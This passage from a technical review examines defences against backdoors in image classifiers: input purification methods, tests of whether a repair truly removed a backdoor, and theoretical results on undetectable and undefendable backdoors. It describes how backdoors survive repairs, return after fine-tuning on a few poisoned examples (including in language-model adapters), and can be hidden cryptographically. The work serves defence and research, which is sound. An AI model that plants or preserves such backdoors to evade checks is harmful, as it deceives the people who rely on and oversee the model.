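where I leaves the picture unchanged. For example, if a block has four pixels with values 110, 90, 130 and 70, the coarse part is 100 for each pixel and the details are +10, −10, +30 and −30. During generation, ZIP keeps pulling the coarse part towards the blurred input and lets the diffusion model supply the details. It does the same with a greyscale copy and averages the two versions. In the later steps, it relies more on the diffusion model's own picture.

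A trigger survives to the extent that it changes the coarse part. A fine checkerboard that adds 40 to two pixels in the block and subtracts 40 from the other two leaves the average at 100, so blurring removes it completely. A white sticker that covers the whole block raises the average to 255, and ZIP preserves it as part of the picture. Shi and colleagues include this leftover term, A†Ap for a trigger p, in their analysis and argue that it is usually small.

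ZIP needs no clean pictures and no information about the classifier, only a ready-made diffusion model. But its results vary widely between papers. For a fixed patch on CIFAR-10, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) report 82.1% accuracy on triggered inputs after ZIP in *SemPurify*. Ahlers and colleagues report 27.2%; Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report 17.3% in *BDFirewall*; and *Lite-BD* (2026) reports 2.2%.

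Patch size may explain part of this. Yu and colleagues used a 2 × 2 pixel patch, while Li and colleagues used a 3 × 3 patch, which leaves more behind after blurring. The networks and training settings also differed. A defender should therefore test ZIP on their own classifier before relying on these figures.

### BDMAE: hiding and restoring suspicious areas

ZIP alters the whole picture even if the trigger is a sticker in one corner. BDMAE, by Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, tries to replace only the sticker. It uses a masked autoencoder, a publicly available network trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, and works as follows:

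1. Divide the picture into a 14 × 14 grid, hide a random 75% of the squares and restore them. Repeat this with different squares.
2. Give each square two scores, one for how poorly the restored square matches the original and one for how often hiding it changes the classifier's label.
3. Hide groups of high-scoring squares, favouring neighbours. Raise a group's scores if hiding it changes the label and lower them if it doesn't. Do this ten times.
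4. Hide the squares that still score highly, up to about a quarter of the picture, then restore them and classify the result.

BDMAE needs only the classifier's labels, but has to query the classifier many times for each picture. Across several small triggers, its larger version reached 91.1% accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 pictures and 96.0% on triggered traffic signs. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1 point on both datasets.

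BDMAE did worse on photographs in 100 ImageNet classes, where clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 69.5%. Accuracy on triggered inputs was higher, at 73.9%. One reason may be that a clean photograph has no trigger to find, so BDMAE sometimes hides part of the object instead.

Sun and colleagues designed BDMAE for local triggers, and it can fail on triggers that spread across the whole picture. When Yu and colleagues blended a faint cartoon cat into CIFAR-10 pictures, BDMAE left attack success at 97% and accuracy on triggered inputs at 2.8%.

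### BDFirewall and REFINE

BDFirewall cleans an image in three stages. First, one network finds a patch and another fills in the area it covered. Next, a third network estimates any faint overlay, and the system subtracts it from the image. Finally, the system adds a little noise to disrupt subtle triggers such as warps, then removes the noise with 20 steps of a diffusion model.

The patch stage runs before the diffusion stage because noise and diffusion smooth the sharp edges that reveal a patch. When Li and colleagues reversed the order, accuracy for a fixed patch fell from 84.7% to between 56% and 63%.

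Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, BDFirewall gave 74.7–90.7% accuracy on triggered inputs and left attack success at 0.9–4.4%. It took 0.12 seconds per image, which Li and colleagues estimate is about 30 times as long as an ordinary prediction. ZIP took 7.49 seconds per image in the same test. Cutting BDFirewall's diffusion steps from 20 to 5 more than halved the time for a batch, but reduced accuracy for a sinusoidal trigger from 74.7% to 55.1%.

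BDFirewall doesn't query the classifier, but the defender has to train its networks on clean pictures with artificial triggers added. In the main tests, those pictures came from CIFAR-10 itself. Training on CIFAR-100 instead lowered accuracy on triggered inputs by 4.9 points on average and clean accuracy by 5.3 points. The artificial triggers were random patches and overlays with an opacity of 10–40%, which resemble several of the attacks in the tests.

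It failed against a backdoor that makes the classifier mislabel green cars. The trigger is the colour of the car, so nothing has been added to the picture that could be removed.

With all these methods, strong changes to a picture remove more triggers but make it harder for the original network to classify. *REFINE* (2025) addresses this by training one module to transform the picture and another to map the network's outputs to the right labels, so the transformed picture doesn't have to keep its original label. Yu and colleagues point out that REFINE relies heavily on clean data from the same distribution as the inputs, which a customer renting a classifier may not have.

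### Cleaning every picture or only the flagged ones

Yu and colleagues' comparison is the most recent. Their method, SemPurify, blurs the picture and restores it with a text-to-image model. A separate network guides the restoration by tagging the original picture, for example with "church" and "tower". The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy on triggered inputs, averaged over five attacks. The times are for larger pictures of 256 × 256 pixels.

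| Method | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Seconds per picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.4%, 10.1% | 98.1%, 5.9% | – |
| ShrinkPad | 65.3%, 43.5% | 51.4%, 44.7% | 0.005 |
| BDMAE | 88.3%, 45.9% | 97.3%, 65.7% | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 75.7%, 71.7% | 81.3%, 75.3% | 1.04 |
| SemPurify | 86.3%, 85.0% | 90.8%, 85.8% | 0.51 |

ShrinkPad's clean accuracy is too low to use it on every traffic sign image. On CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad also left attack success at 91% when the attacker had trained the backdoor to withstand transformations like ShrinkPad's.

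SemPurify recovers the most true labels in this comparison, but using it on every traffic sign would lower clean accuracy by 7.3 points. A defender can avoid most of that loss by cleaning only the signs that a detector flags. If the detector wrongly flags 8% of clean signs, and cleaning harms those signs no more than others, the loss is about 0.6 points. But any triggered sign the detector misses goes to the network unchanged.

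For a defender who can read the activations, FIRE is more practical than SemPurify in a moving car because it is faster, particularly when it uses ShrinkPad for the altered copies. But it is too inaccurate on warped signs to depend on, so it is better as a stopgap while the defender prepares a permanent repair. Someone who rents the classifier can't make that repair and has to keep cleaning flagged pictures for as long as they use it.

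## Testing whether a repair removed the backdoor

A repaired traffic-sign classifier might give the attacker's label to only 1% of signs with the yellow sticker. The defender should first check that this figure comes from signs that were left out of the retraining. If the repair used generated stickers, the test should also include some real signs from the quarantine whose labels a person has checked, since the real sticker may differ from the generated one.

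Even a well-measured attack success rate covers only one trigger and one set of weights. Other inputs may still activate the backdoor, and later training may bring it back. The repair may also have made the network worse at recognising some ordinary signs. A defender can test for all three problems before using the repaired network.

### Other inputs that still work

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested whether a network that ignores the known trigger has lost the backdoor. They planted patch, blend, warp and input-dependent backdoors in two architectures, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. After repairing the networks, they looked for small changes to individual images that still produced the attacker's label without the original trigger.

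The three repairs tested were NAD, the distillation method; BAN, which fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons; and retraining on pictures with the real trigger and correct labels. The table gives the success rates after BAN and NAD for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Backdoor | BAN: original trigger | BAN: other inputs | NAD: original trigger | NAD: other inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
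| Fixed patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-dependent | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Networks without a backdoor also gave the attacker's label to about 10% of triggered pictures in this test, so the original triggers had almost stopped working in all but one case.

Of the three, retraining with the real trigger is closest to the online repair in *NNoculation*, and amounts to having a perfect trigger generator. It lowered the original trigger's success to about chance, except for the input-dependent trigger, but other inputs often remained highly effective. Retraining on the altered pictures didn't help much either. On CIFAR-10, new alterations still succeeded at least 95% of the time for the patch, blend and warp backdoors.

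Abad, Franch and colleagues attribute this to the shift that a trigger causes in the network's internal activations, which FIRE is meant to subtract. In a network with a patch backdoor, moving a clean picture's activations 60% of the way along the average shift raised the probability of the attacker's label to about 90%. Many different changes to a picture can cause a similar shift, and retraining on one of them may stop only that one from triggering the backdoor.

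The experiment is weaker because it doesn't run the same search on networks that never had a backdoor. Alterations tailored to a picture can fool most image classifiers, so some of these inputs would probably have worked even without a backdoor.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, provide this comparison for a similar search, which looks for small changes that make the original trigger work again. On CIFAR-10, after the four most effective of six repairs, the original triggers succeeded 2–7% of the time on average and the changed ones 85–96%. They then ran the search on networks without a backdoor:

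| Architecture and dataset | Success without a backdoor | Success after repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |

A success rate of 80% on a repaired CIFAR-10 network is weak evidence of a remaining backdoor, because the search did as well on a network that never had one. The 31-point gap on Tiny-ImageNet is much stronger evidence. When the search could only query the network and see its predicted scores, the average gap across the four settings was 12 points (53.4% against 41.4%).

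Zhu, Liang and Wu also looked for the backdoor inside the repaired networks. They picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger and measured how similar their activations on triggered pictures were to those in the original network. If S is this similarity for the repaired network and S₀ the similarity for a network without a backdoor, the score at each layer is

(S − S₀) / (1 − S₀),

which they average over the layers. The original network scores 1 and the backdoor-free one scores 0. With a similarity of 0.8 after repair and 0.3 without a backdoor, for example, the score is 0.71. Many repaired networks scored high even though the original trigger rarely worked on them, and for most attacks, higher scores went with easier reactivation.

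A customer can't calculate this score without a backdoor-free network. For an all-to-one backdoor, the customer could instead search for altered inputs that produce each label in turn. If "speed limit" is much easier to reach than the other labels, the repair probably didn't fully remove the backdoor. This is a rougher control, since some labels are naturally easier to reach than others. The search must also target specific labels, because when Abad, Franch and colleagues looked for alterations that caused any wrong label, the attacker's label was among the least common results, even before repair.

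### Backdoors that return after further training

A defender will probably train the network again after the repair, perhaps to add a new type of sign or deal with another trigger. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training can restore the backdoor. They fine-tuned repaired CIFAR-10 networks for five passes on 1,000 pictures, all clean except for one to ten that had the trigger and the attacker's label.

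The table shows attack success before and after this training, and its column headings give the number of triggered pictures. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the original training data.

| Repair | Fixed patch (5) | Blend (1) | Invisible, differs by picture (10) | Clean-label (2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None needed: never had a backdoor | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
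| Retraining on the real trigger | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| ANP (pruning) | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| I-BAU (unlearning) | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94.0% | 2.5% → 99.3% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 78.9% | 4.8% → 72.2% | 3.1% → 97.9% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
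| BTI-DBF (trigger inversion) | 1.1% → 100% | 0% → 99.8% | 2.5% → 68.6% | 2.6% → 100% |

The first row makes these results convincing because a backdoor-free network learned almost nothing from the same pictures. The repaired networks must therefore have kept something that helped them relearn the trigger. The number of triggered pictures matters, though, as Min and colleagues report that a clean network would also have learned the trigger from ten pictures with the patch instead of five.

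The second row is encouraging for online repair, which also retrains on triggered pictures with correct labels. But in the last row, the backdoor came back after BTI-DBF, which does the same with triggers recovered by inversion. Earlier experiments suggested that an inexact copy of the trigger is enough to lower attack success, but the reduction may not last. A generator trained on 200 flagged pictures could produce triggers closer to the real one than inversion does, but nobody appears to have run this test on a network repaired that way.

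Retraining on the real trigger therefore passed this test, although other inputs still activated the backdoor in networks that Abad, Franch and colleagues repaired in much the same way. The two results are compatible because a network can unlearn one trigger thoroughly and still respond to others.

A defender who updates the repaired classifier on recent inputs, using the original network's labels, could accidentally restore the backdoor if any of those inputs contain the trigger. In the test, a single triggered picture among 1,000 raised the blended trigger's success rate to between 55% and 100% on the networks repaired by the five ordinary methods.

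Min and colleagues found that an attacker may not need any further training. Small extra changes to triggered pictures raised attack success on repaired networks by 66 points on average. Their first version of these changes also fooled a network without a backdoor, so they looked for changes that would not affect correctly repaired networks. These new pictures rarely fooled clean networks, so their success on a repaired network is better evidence of a remaining backdoor than the success of altered inputs that might fool any classifier.

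Larger models show the same pattern. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), four repairs lowered attack success on language-model adapters (small sets of extra weights) to 0%, but one training pass over five poisoned examples raised it to 92–100%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that 50 poisoned examples restored high attack success after two pruning repairs. Attack success returned much more slowly after the paper's own repair, which removes particular directions from the weights.

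A defender with no backdoor-free network for comparison could use an invented trigger as a control. They would make two copies of the repaired network, then train one on a few pictures with the attacker's trigger and the other on the same number of pictures with an invented trigger of similar size. If the first copy learns its trigger much faster than the second, the repair is probably incomplete.

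### Moving further from the original weights

To explain why backdoors return, Min and colleagues tested networks with weights on the straight line between the original weights θ₀ and the repaired weights, as Wei and colleagues did for fine-tuning. For the ordinary repairs, attack success rose above 20% once the weights were more than halfway back to the original. For the network retrained on the real trigger, attack success stayed at 2% or less until the weights were about 80% of the way back. Ordinary repairs stop soon after the trigger stops working, so a little more training can move the weights back to where the trigger works.

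Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), keeps correcting the backdoor after it has stopped working on the current network. Each training step has three parts:

1. Take the current weights θ and move them a distance ρ back towards the original: θ′ = θ + ρ(θ₀ − θ) / ‖θ₀ − θ‖.
2. Calculate how the weights at θ′ should change to classify clean and triggered pictures correctly.
3. Make that change to θ.

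The backdoor is stronger at θ′ than at θ, so there is still an error to correct even when the current network ignores the trigger. PAM uses triggers from BTI-DBF, the inversion method that failed the test when used alone. With PAM, the attack success rate after further training averaged 4.6% on CIFAR-10, 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Clean accuracy fell by 1.9, 3.3 and 4.9 points respectively, while the paper describes the loss as about 2%. For the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced attack success after further training from 33.3% to 0.3%. It also reduced clean accuracy after repair from 94.0% to 92.0%. The defender can choose ρ by clean accuracy, as in the grid search for the patched network. But the main CIFAR-10 results used different values of ρ for different attacks, which a defender could do only by knowing the attack.

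Zhu, Hu and colleagues found that PAM worked against patch, warp and input-dependent triggers but not against a reflection, a sinusoidal pattern or Narcissus, a clean-label attack. For their own method, BI-BAU, attack success after further training averaged 12.5%, close to the 10.0% they measured for an idealised repair. A defender with captured inputs could try PAM with pictures from the trigger generator instead of inverted triggers, though this combination is untested.

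### Losses that average accuracy hides

The next test concerns ordinary pictures. Suppose a defender has 100 clean pictures of each of four signs and compares two repairs. These are invented numbers of correct answers:

| Sign | Original network | Repair A | Repair B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Speed limit | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Yield | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| No entry | 90 | 90 | 100 |
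| Total | 360 of 400 | 360 of 400 | 360 of 400 |

All three networks are 90% accurate, but a car running repair B would misread four times as many stop signs as before.

Song and colleagues measure this by comparing each class's accuracy before and after repair. If a class's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, its loss is 30 points, and if its accuracy rises, its loss is zero. The change in overall accuracy is the average of the classes' changes, weighted by the number of test pictures in each. A large loss in one class can therefore have little or no effect on overall accuracy, either because other classes gain, as in repair B, or because the class contains only a small share of the test pictures. With 100 equally common classes, a 50-point loss in one lowers overall accuracy by only half a point if the others don't change.

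In experiments, some repairs that looked successful greatly reduced accuracy on individual classes. When ANP removed a patch backdoor from a CIFAR-100 network, overall clean accuracy fell by 1.91 points, but accuracy on the attacker's target class fell by 52 points. In a traffic-sign classifier with an input-dependent trigger, I-BAU raised overall accuracy by 0.69 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected sign fell by 25 points.

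Checking only the target class isn't enough. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class was never the worst affected. Different repairs also tended to damage different classes. When Song and colleagues compared the worst-affected fifth of classes for pairs of repairs, the two groups typically shared only 22% of the classes that appeared in either.

Some of these losses are probably due to chance. If a repair randomly changed 15% of CIFAR-100 answers, with equal numbers going from right to wrong and from wrong to right, accuracy on a class with 100 test pictures would typically vary by about 4 points. The worst of 100 classes would then lose about 10 points, even though the repair did no particular damage to that class. Losses of 25 or 52 points are far too large to explain this way, but chance could explain a loss of 9 points, the smallest reported for the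 worst CIFAR-100 class.

Class accuracies can also hide new errors. Repair A and the original network both classify 90 stop signs correctly, but they may not be the same 90. If Repair A correctly classifies the ten signs that the original misread, it must misread ten that the original got right. Across the four classes, it could have introduced as many as 40 new errors without changing any figure in the table. The defender can find these errors by comparing the two networks' answers on each picture.

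This comparison is also useful when there are too few clean pictures to measure accuracy on each class, as with nine pictures per person in the face-recognition case. The defender can run the repaired network and the one it will replace on recent unlabeled inputs, and a person then only has to label a sample of the inputs on which the two disagree.

### What published tests leave out

A defender can't substitute published results for these tests. *SoK*, by Abad, Krček and colleagues, examined 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet dataset with its 1,000 classes. Most experiments used networks from the ResNet family, and few used transformers.

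By the paper's own count, about 58% of the defences faced an attacker who knew how they worked, although its introduction says that defences are "almost never" tested this way. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence took to run, and most didn't discuss its effect on a network without a backdoor.

Abad, Krček and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, using the defences' default settings. On ImageNet, only Metasift kept clean accuracy high (roughly 66–80%) and the attack success rate near zero. The other defences either left the attack working or made the network nearly useless on ordinary pictures. Metasift works on the training data before training begins, so a customer who receives a finished network can't use it.

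BaDExpert is an example of how much results can change between experiments. Xie and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 5.1% on CIFAR-10, but in the *SoK* experiments on CIFAR-100 it was between 67% and 99%, depending on how much of the training data the attacker had poisoned. The *SoK* experiments used default settings, which may explain part of the difference, and Abad, Krček and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defences by not tuning them. But a defender can't tune a defence against a trigger without seeing the trigger before release.

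A single run can also be misleading. When one CIFAR-100 experiment was repeated ten times for each defence, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences, while clean accuracy was mostly stable. A defender who saw only the best run could not tell from clean accuracy that the attack succeeded more often in other runs. Computing time was another obstacle. The successful experiments took more than 170 days in total, and several defences did not finish within ten hours.

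### An acceptance checklist

Before replacing the deployed network, the defender should:

1. Look for other inputs that produce the attacker's label, and compare the success rate with that of a backdoor-free network or with other labels. Abad, Franch and colleagues found such inputs after the original trigger had almost stopped working.
2. Fine-tune a spare copy on about 1,000 pictures, including a few with the trigger and the attacker's label, and reject the repair if the trigger returns much faster than in a control. Min and colleagues saw this with all five ordinary repairs. The defender should then delete the copy.
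3. Compare clean accuracy class by class, then look at the individual pictures that the repaired network newly gets wrong. Song and colleagues found a 25-point loss on one traffic sign even though overall accuracy had risen.
4. Repeat the repair several times and judge it by the spread of results, given the variation that Abad, Krček and colleagues found between runs.
5. Run the tests on the architecture and type of picture that the classifier will actually handle, since the defences in *SoK* often failed on larger datasets.
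6. Include an attacker who knows how the repair works, because about 42% of the surveyed defences had no such test.
7. Time the whole repair on the defender's own hardware, because published papers seldom give this figure and attacks can continue until the repair is finished.

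## What online repair cannot guarantee

Online repair learns from attacks that have already happened, so it can't prevent the first ones. A photo-sorting service can probably tolerate a few dozen wrong labels before *NNoculation* finishes its first repair, but a car may not be able to tolerate even one misread stop sign.

### Too little data, or the wrong data

A rarely used trigger can still succeed many times, although Veldanda and colleagues argue that it does little harm. If 0.1% of a million inputs carry the sunglasses trigger, the patched network would give the attacker's label to about 350 of those 1,000 inputs, and each of those errors could unlock a door. By the purity formula, only two or three of every 200 quarantined faces would be wearing the sunglasses, so the generator would have almost nothing to learn from. A trigger that the attacker uses only once leaves at most one picture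 in the quarantine, and none if it fooled both networks.

A natural change in the inputs, such as a new design of stop sign, can look like an attack. If the new signs filled the quarantine, the generator would learn to turn old signs into new ones. Retraining on the generated images might be useful, but the defender could wrongly conclude that they had removed a backdoor.

The attacker also supplies some of the repair data. Anyone who can send inputs can influence what enters the quarantine and therefore what the generator learns. In *NNoculation*, the attacker can't insert wrong labels directly, because the labels come from the clean validation pictures. But they could still provoke unnecessary repairs or make the real trigger harder to learn. The defender should keep the previous pair of networks in case a repair makes things worse.

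### Attackers who know how the repair works

Veldanda and colleagues ran two tests of this kind, one with noise in the training pictures and one with triggers used in sequence, and reported final attack success of at most 3.48% in both. But the noise was a poor attack, because on six of the eight networks less of the backdoor survived the first stage than without it. For the sunglasses trigger, attack success after that stage was 19.8% with noise and 35.2% without. The noise also lowered the original clean accuracy of the two three-trigger networks by about 5 points, which a customer might notice. The 3.48% figure is therefore weak evidence that the defence would withstand a determined attacker, and Veldanda and colleagues leave stronger attacks to future work.

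Some triggers made BaDExpert's scores worse than guessing, which shows that stronger attacks can matter. Those triggers target only the flagging of inputs. An attacker could also target the generator or the retraining, but neither of *NNoculation*'s two tests directly attacks them.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A defence that has survived many attacks might still fail against another. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors evade every efficient test of the network. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

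One construction adds a digital-signature check to any classifier. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check one. The classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and if the signature is valid, the added component chooses the label. Assuming one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This is true even for a defender who can read the weights, although that defender might notice the signature check, which the construction isn't designed to hide.

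The other construction withstands a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that gives a network's only hidden layer random weights and trains just the output layer. The attacker follows this method but hides a secret pattern in the random weights. Telling these weights from ordinary random ones would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar construction for networks with ReLU, a common activation function, relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph.

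These networks are much simpler than the image classifiers that defenders want to repair, and their hidden layer is never trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

They do prove, however, that any network has an equivalent, with one more layer and a similar size, whose weights don't change under gradient descent, whatever the loss function. All the fine-tuning methods above use gradient descent, so none of them would remove a backdoor from such a network. The defender would at least notice that training had no effect and could refuse to use the network.

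### What a triggered input gives away

The undetectability results concern a defender trying to distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one without a triggered input. After release, the attacker has to send such an input to get the wrong label. If the network then labels a stop sign "speed limit", a person or an unrelated classifier can still label it correctly, however well the backdoor is hidden in the weights. Getting a reliable second label for every input is harder. A patched copy of the network provides one only if patching has weakened the backdoor.

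How much a defender can learn from triggered inputs depends on how the backdoor is constructed. The random-features backdoor adds the same secret vector to every input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that one triggered input is enough for an observer to trigger the backdoor on others. The observer would presumably also need the clean version of that input to isolate the vector, but a defender with many flagged inputs could estimate the fixed vector by subtracting the average clean image from the average flagged image.

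The signature backdoor isn't exposed this way. A trigger generator would have to forge signatures, and seeing valid ones doesn't help with that. But a defender who has found the signature check can use it to flag every triggered input, because checking a signature requires only the public key.

A defender can also neutralise some triggers without recognising them, by averaging the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the input. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with this averaging, two inputs less than a chosen distance σ apart get nearly the same output. A trigger much smaller than σ therefore has little effect. But accuracy falls as σ grows, and an attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger.

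Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more encouraging result about attackers who can only poison training data. The poisoned examples have to teach the network which inputs count as triggered. A defender with as many examples from the same distribution, correctly labelled as triggered or not, could run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

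Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models applied the rule to new sequences with 86–94% accuracy after 10,000 triggered examples, and the defender's models did so with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, both sides' models stayed at chance, about 50%.

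A quarantine doesn't meet the proof's requirements, because its inputs have no reliable labels and it leaves out triggered inputs that fooled both networks. The proof also doesn't cover the usual threat model for online repair, in which the attacker controls the whole training process and could use methods other than poisoned labels.

### No detector works against every attacker

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reach a negative result without cryptography in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. In their model, clean training examples come from a distribution P₀ and poisoned ones from P_b. The detector must decide whether a training set of N examples includes poisoned ones, with an error probability of at most α. It must do this for every pair of distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 for identical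 distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

They prove that the detector needs

N ≥ (log 2α)/2 + √[(log 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) log(1/(2α))],

where |X| is the number of possible examples. This applies even to a detector that sees the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly, which is far more than a customer with a finished network has. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, CIFAR-10 would need at least 10^3697 training pictures, and it has 50,000. If |X| is infinite, no detector can guarantee better results than guessing.

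The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any possible picture, while poisoned examples all come from the same random 0.1% of those pictures. The detector doesn't know which 0.1%, so clean and poisoned examples look alike until the training set is large enough to contain repeats.

The "clean" pictures in this example are random pixels, which also shows how demanding the theorem's standard for detection is. Detecting stickers on photographs of road signs is much easier. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in particular cases but conclude that every detector needs some assumption about the attacker or the data. The main assumption behind the two-network rule is that patching changes how the network responds to the trigger.

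The result extends to deciding whether a single input carries a trigger. If there are infinitely many possible examples, no universal detector can guarantee an error below r, the smaller of two probabilities: that the network and the input are both clean, and that the network has a backdoor and the input has a trigger. If the second probability is the smaller one, at 1%, a detector that never raises an alarm is wrong 1% of the time, and no universal detector can guarantee a lower error. But the result requires r to be above zero, so it doesn't apply if the defender already knows that the network has a backdoor. It also covers only one input at a time, while an online defender can look for a pattern across thousands of inputs.

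### Judging one input at run time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, also study the decision that a detector makes about each input. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary classifier f with two possible outputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f* that disagrees with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
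4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which. They can read the whole classifier.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension of the class of classifiers that f and f* come from. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels. Detection is therefore reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

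The winning strategy resembles making a patched copy. The defender trains new classifiers on small random samples labelled by the suspect classifier, then checks whether most of them give the input the same label as the suspect classifier does. Each sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f* differs from f, so most of the new classifiers don't learn the backdoor. The proof bounds the failure probability at about 15dε. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, that is 1.5%. If d is 10 million, as it could be for a large neural network, the bound at the same ε is greater than 1 and guarantees nothing.

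In practice, the defender has limited computing time. Christiano and colleagues prove that if a class of classifiers can be learned efficiently, it can also be defended efficiently. Defence can even be faster than learning. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to count the yes-or-no questions the tree asks before it answers. A path with 20 different questions handles about one random input in a million, so an input that takes such a path is suspicious.

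Small circuits, a class broad enough to include neural networks, are not efficiently defendable in general, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Under these assumptions, an attacker can change a classifier's answer on one input and hide the change so well that the defender does hardly better than guessing, even when given the triggered input and the full classifier.

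The proof uses a classifier whose correct answers look random, so the input gives no clue to the right answer. A person, however, can still recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it. The theorem therefore rules out a general efficient method that relies on the classifier alone, but not a defence that uses outside knowledge about signs.

The positive results don't directly apply to the sticker attack, because they require a randomly chosen trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger x*, they could design the original and backdoored classifiers so that their roles could be swapped, and no defence would work.

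### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker choose the input but makes assumptions about the true labels. Its method never relies on the suspect model's answer to that input.

Suppose the true answers are close to a linear function, as they might be when predicting a price from several measurements. To estimate the answer at an input x*, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through x* and extrapolates. If the points are 4 and 6 units from x* in the same direction and the model outputs 14 and 16, the estimate at x* is 10. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median estimate. The pairs are chosen so that each point on its own is a uniformly random input, and the model is accurate on most such inputs, so a backdoor at x* can't control the result.

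The defender needs no labelled data and can treat the model as a black box, but the model must be very precise. To guarantee an error of at most δ on inputs with n values, the basic method needs the model to be within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs. A 32 × 32 colour picture has 3,072 values, so the model would have to be about 61,000 times as precise as the corrected answer. A refined version loses less precision if the noise in the true labels isn't malicious.

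Goldwasser and colleagues also cover polynomials and functions with a few dominant Fourier coefficients, such as shallow decision trees. In the Fourier case, the defender uses the suspect model to identify the dominant coefficients, then re-estimates them from clean labelled data to build a complete new model.

The method queries random points from the whole input space, so it mostly avoids the area around x*. Averaging noisy copies is less safe, because an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers throughout that area. But the method's guarantees hold only if the distribution of inputs is known, and usually uniform, and the labels follow one of these simple formulas. Traffic-sign photographs meet neither condition. Even where the method applies, it guarantees only that answers are accurate on average and almost independent of the backdoor, so an individual answer can still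 be wrong.

### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

Pichler and colleagues' bound is statistical, so no advance in cryptography can affect it. But the 2022 undetectable backdoors and the result about circuits depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions.

The lattice assumption came into doubt in August 2026, when Daniel Simon posted a draft of a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely related to lattice problems. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry soon refuted it. Bernstein (2026) describes their computer-checked proof that the amount of computation the algorithm needs, divided by its chance of success, is at least 2^(n/9), which is exponential in the problem size n. *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) concluded that the draft had not changed the standing of the lattice assumptions behind current encryption standards. Simon revised the draft in October, but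 the refutation still stood as of 11 October.

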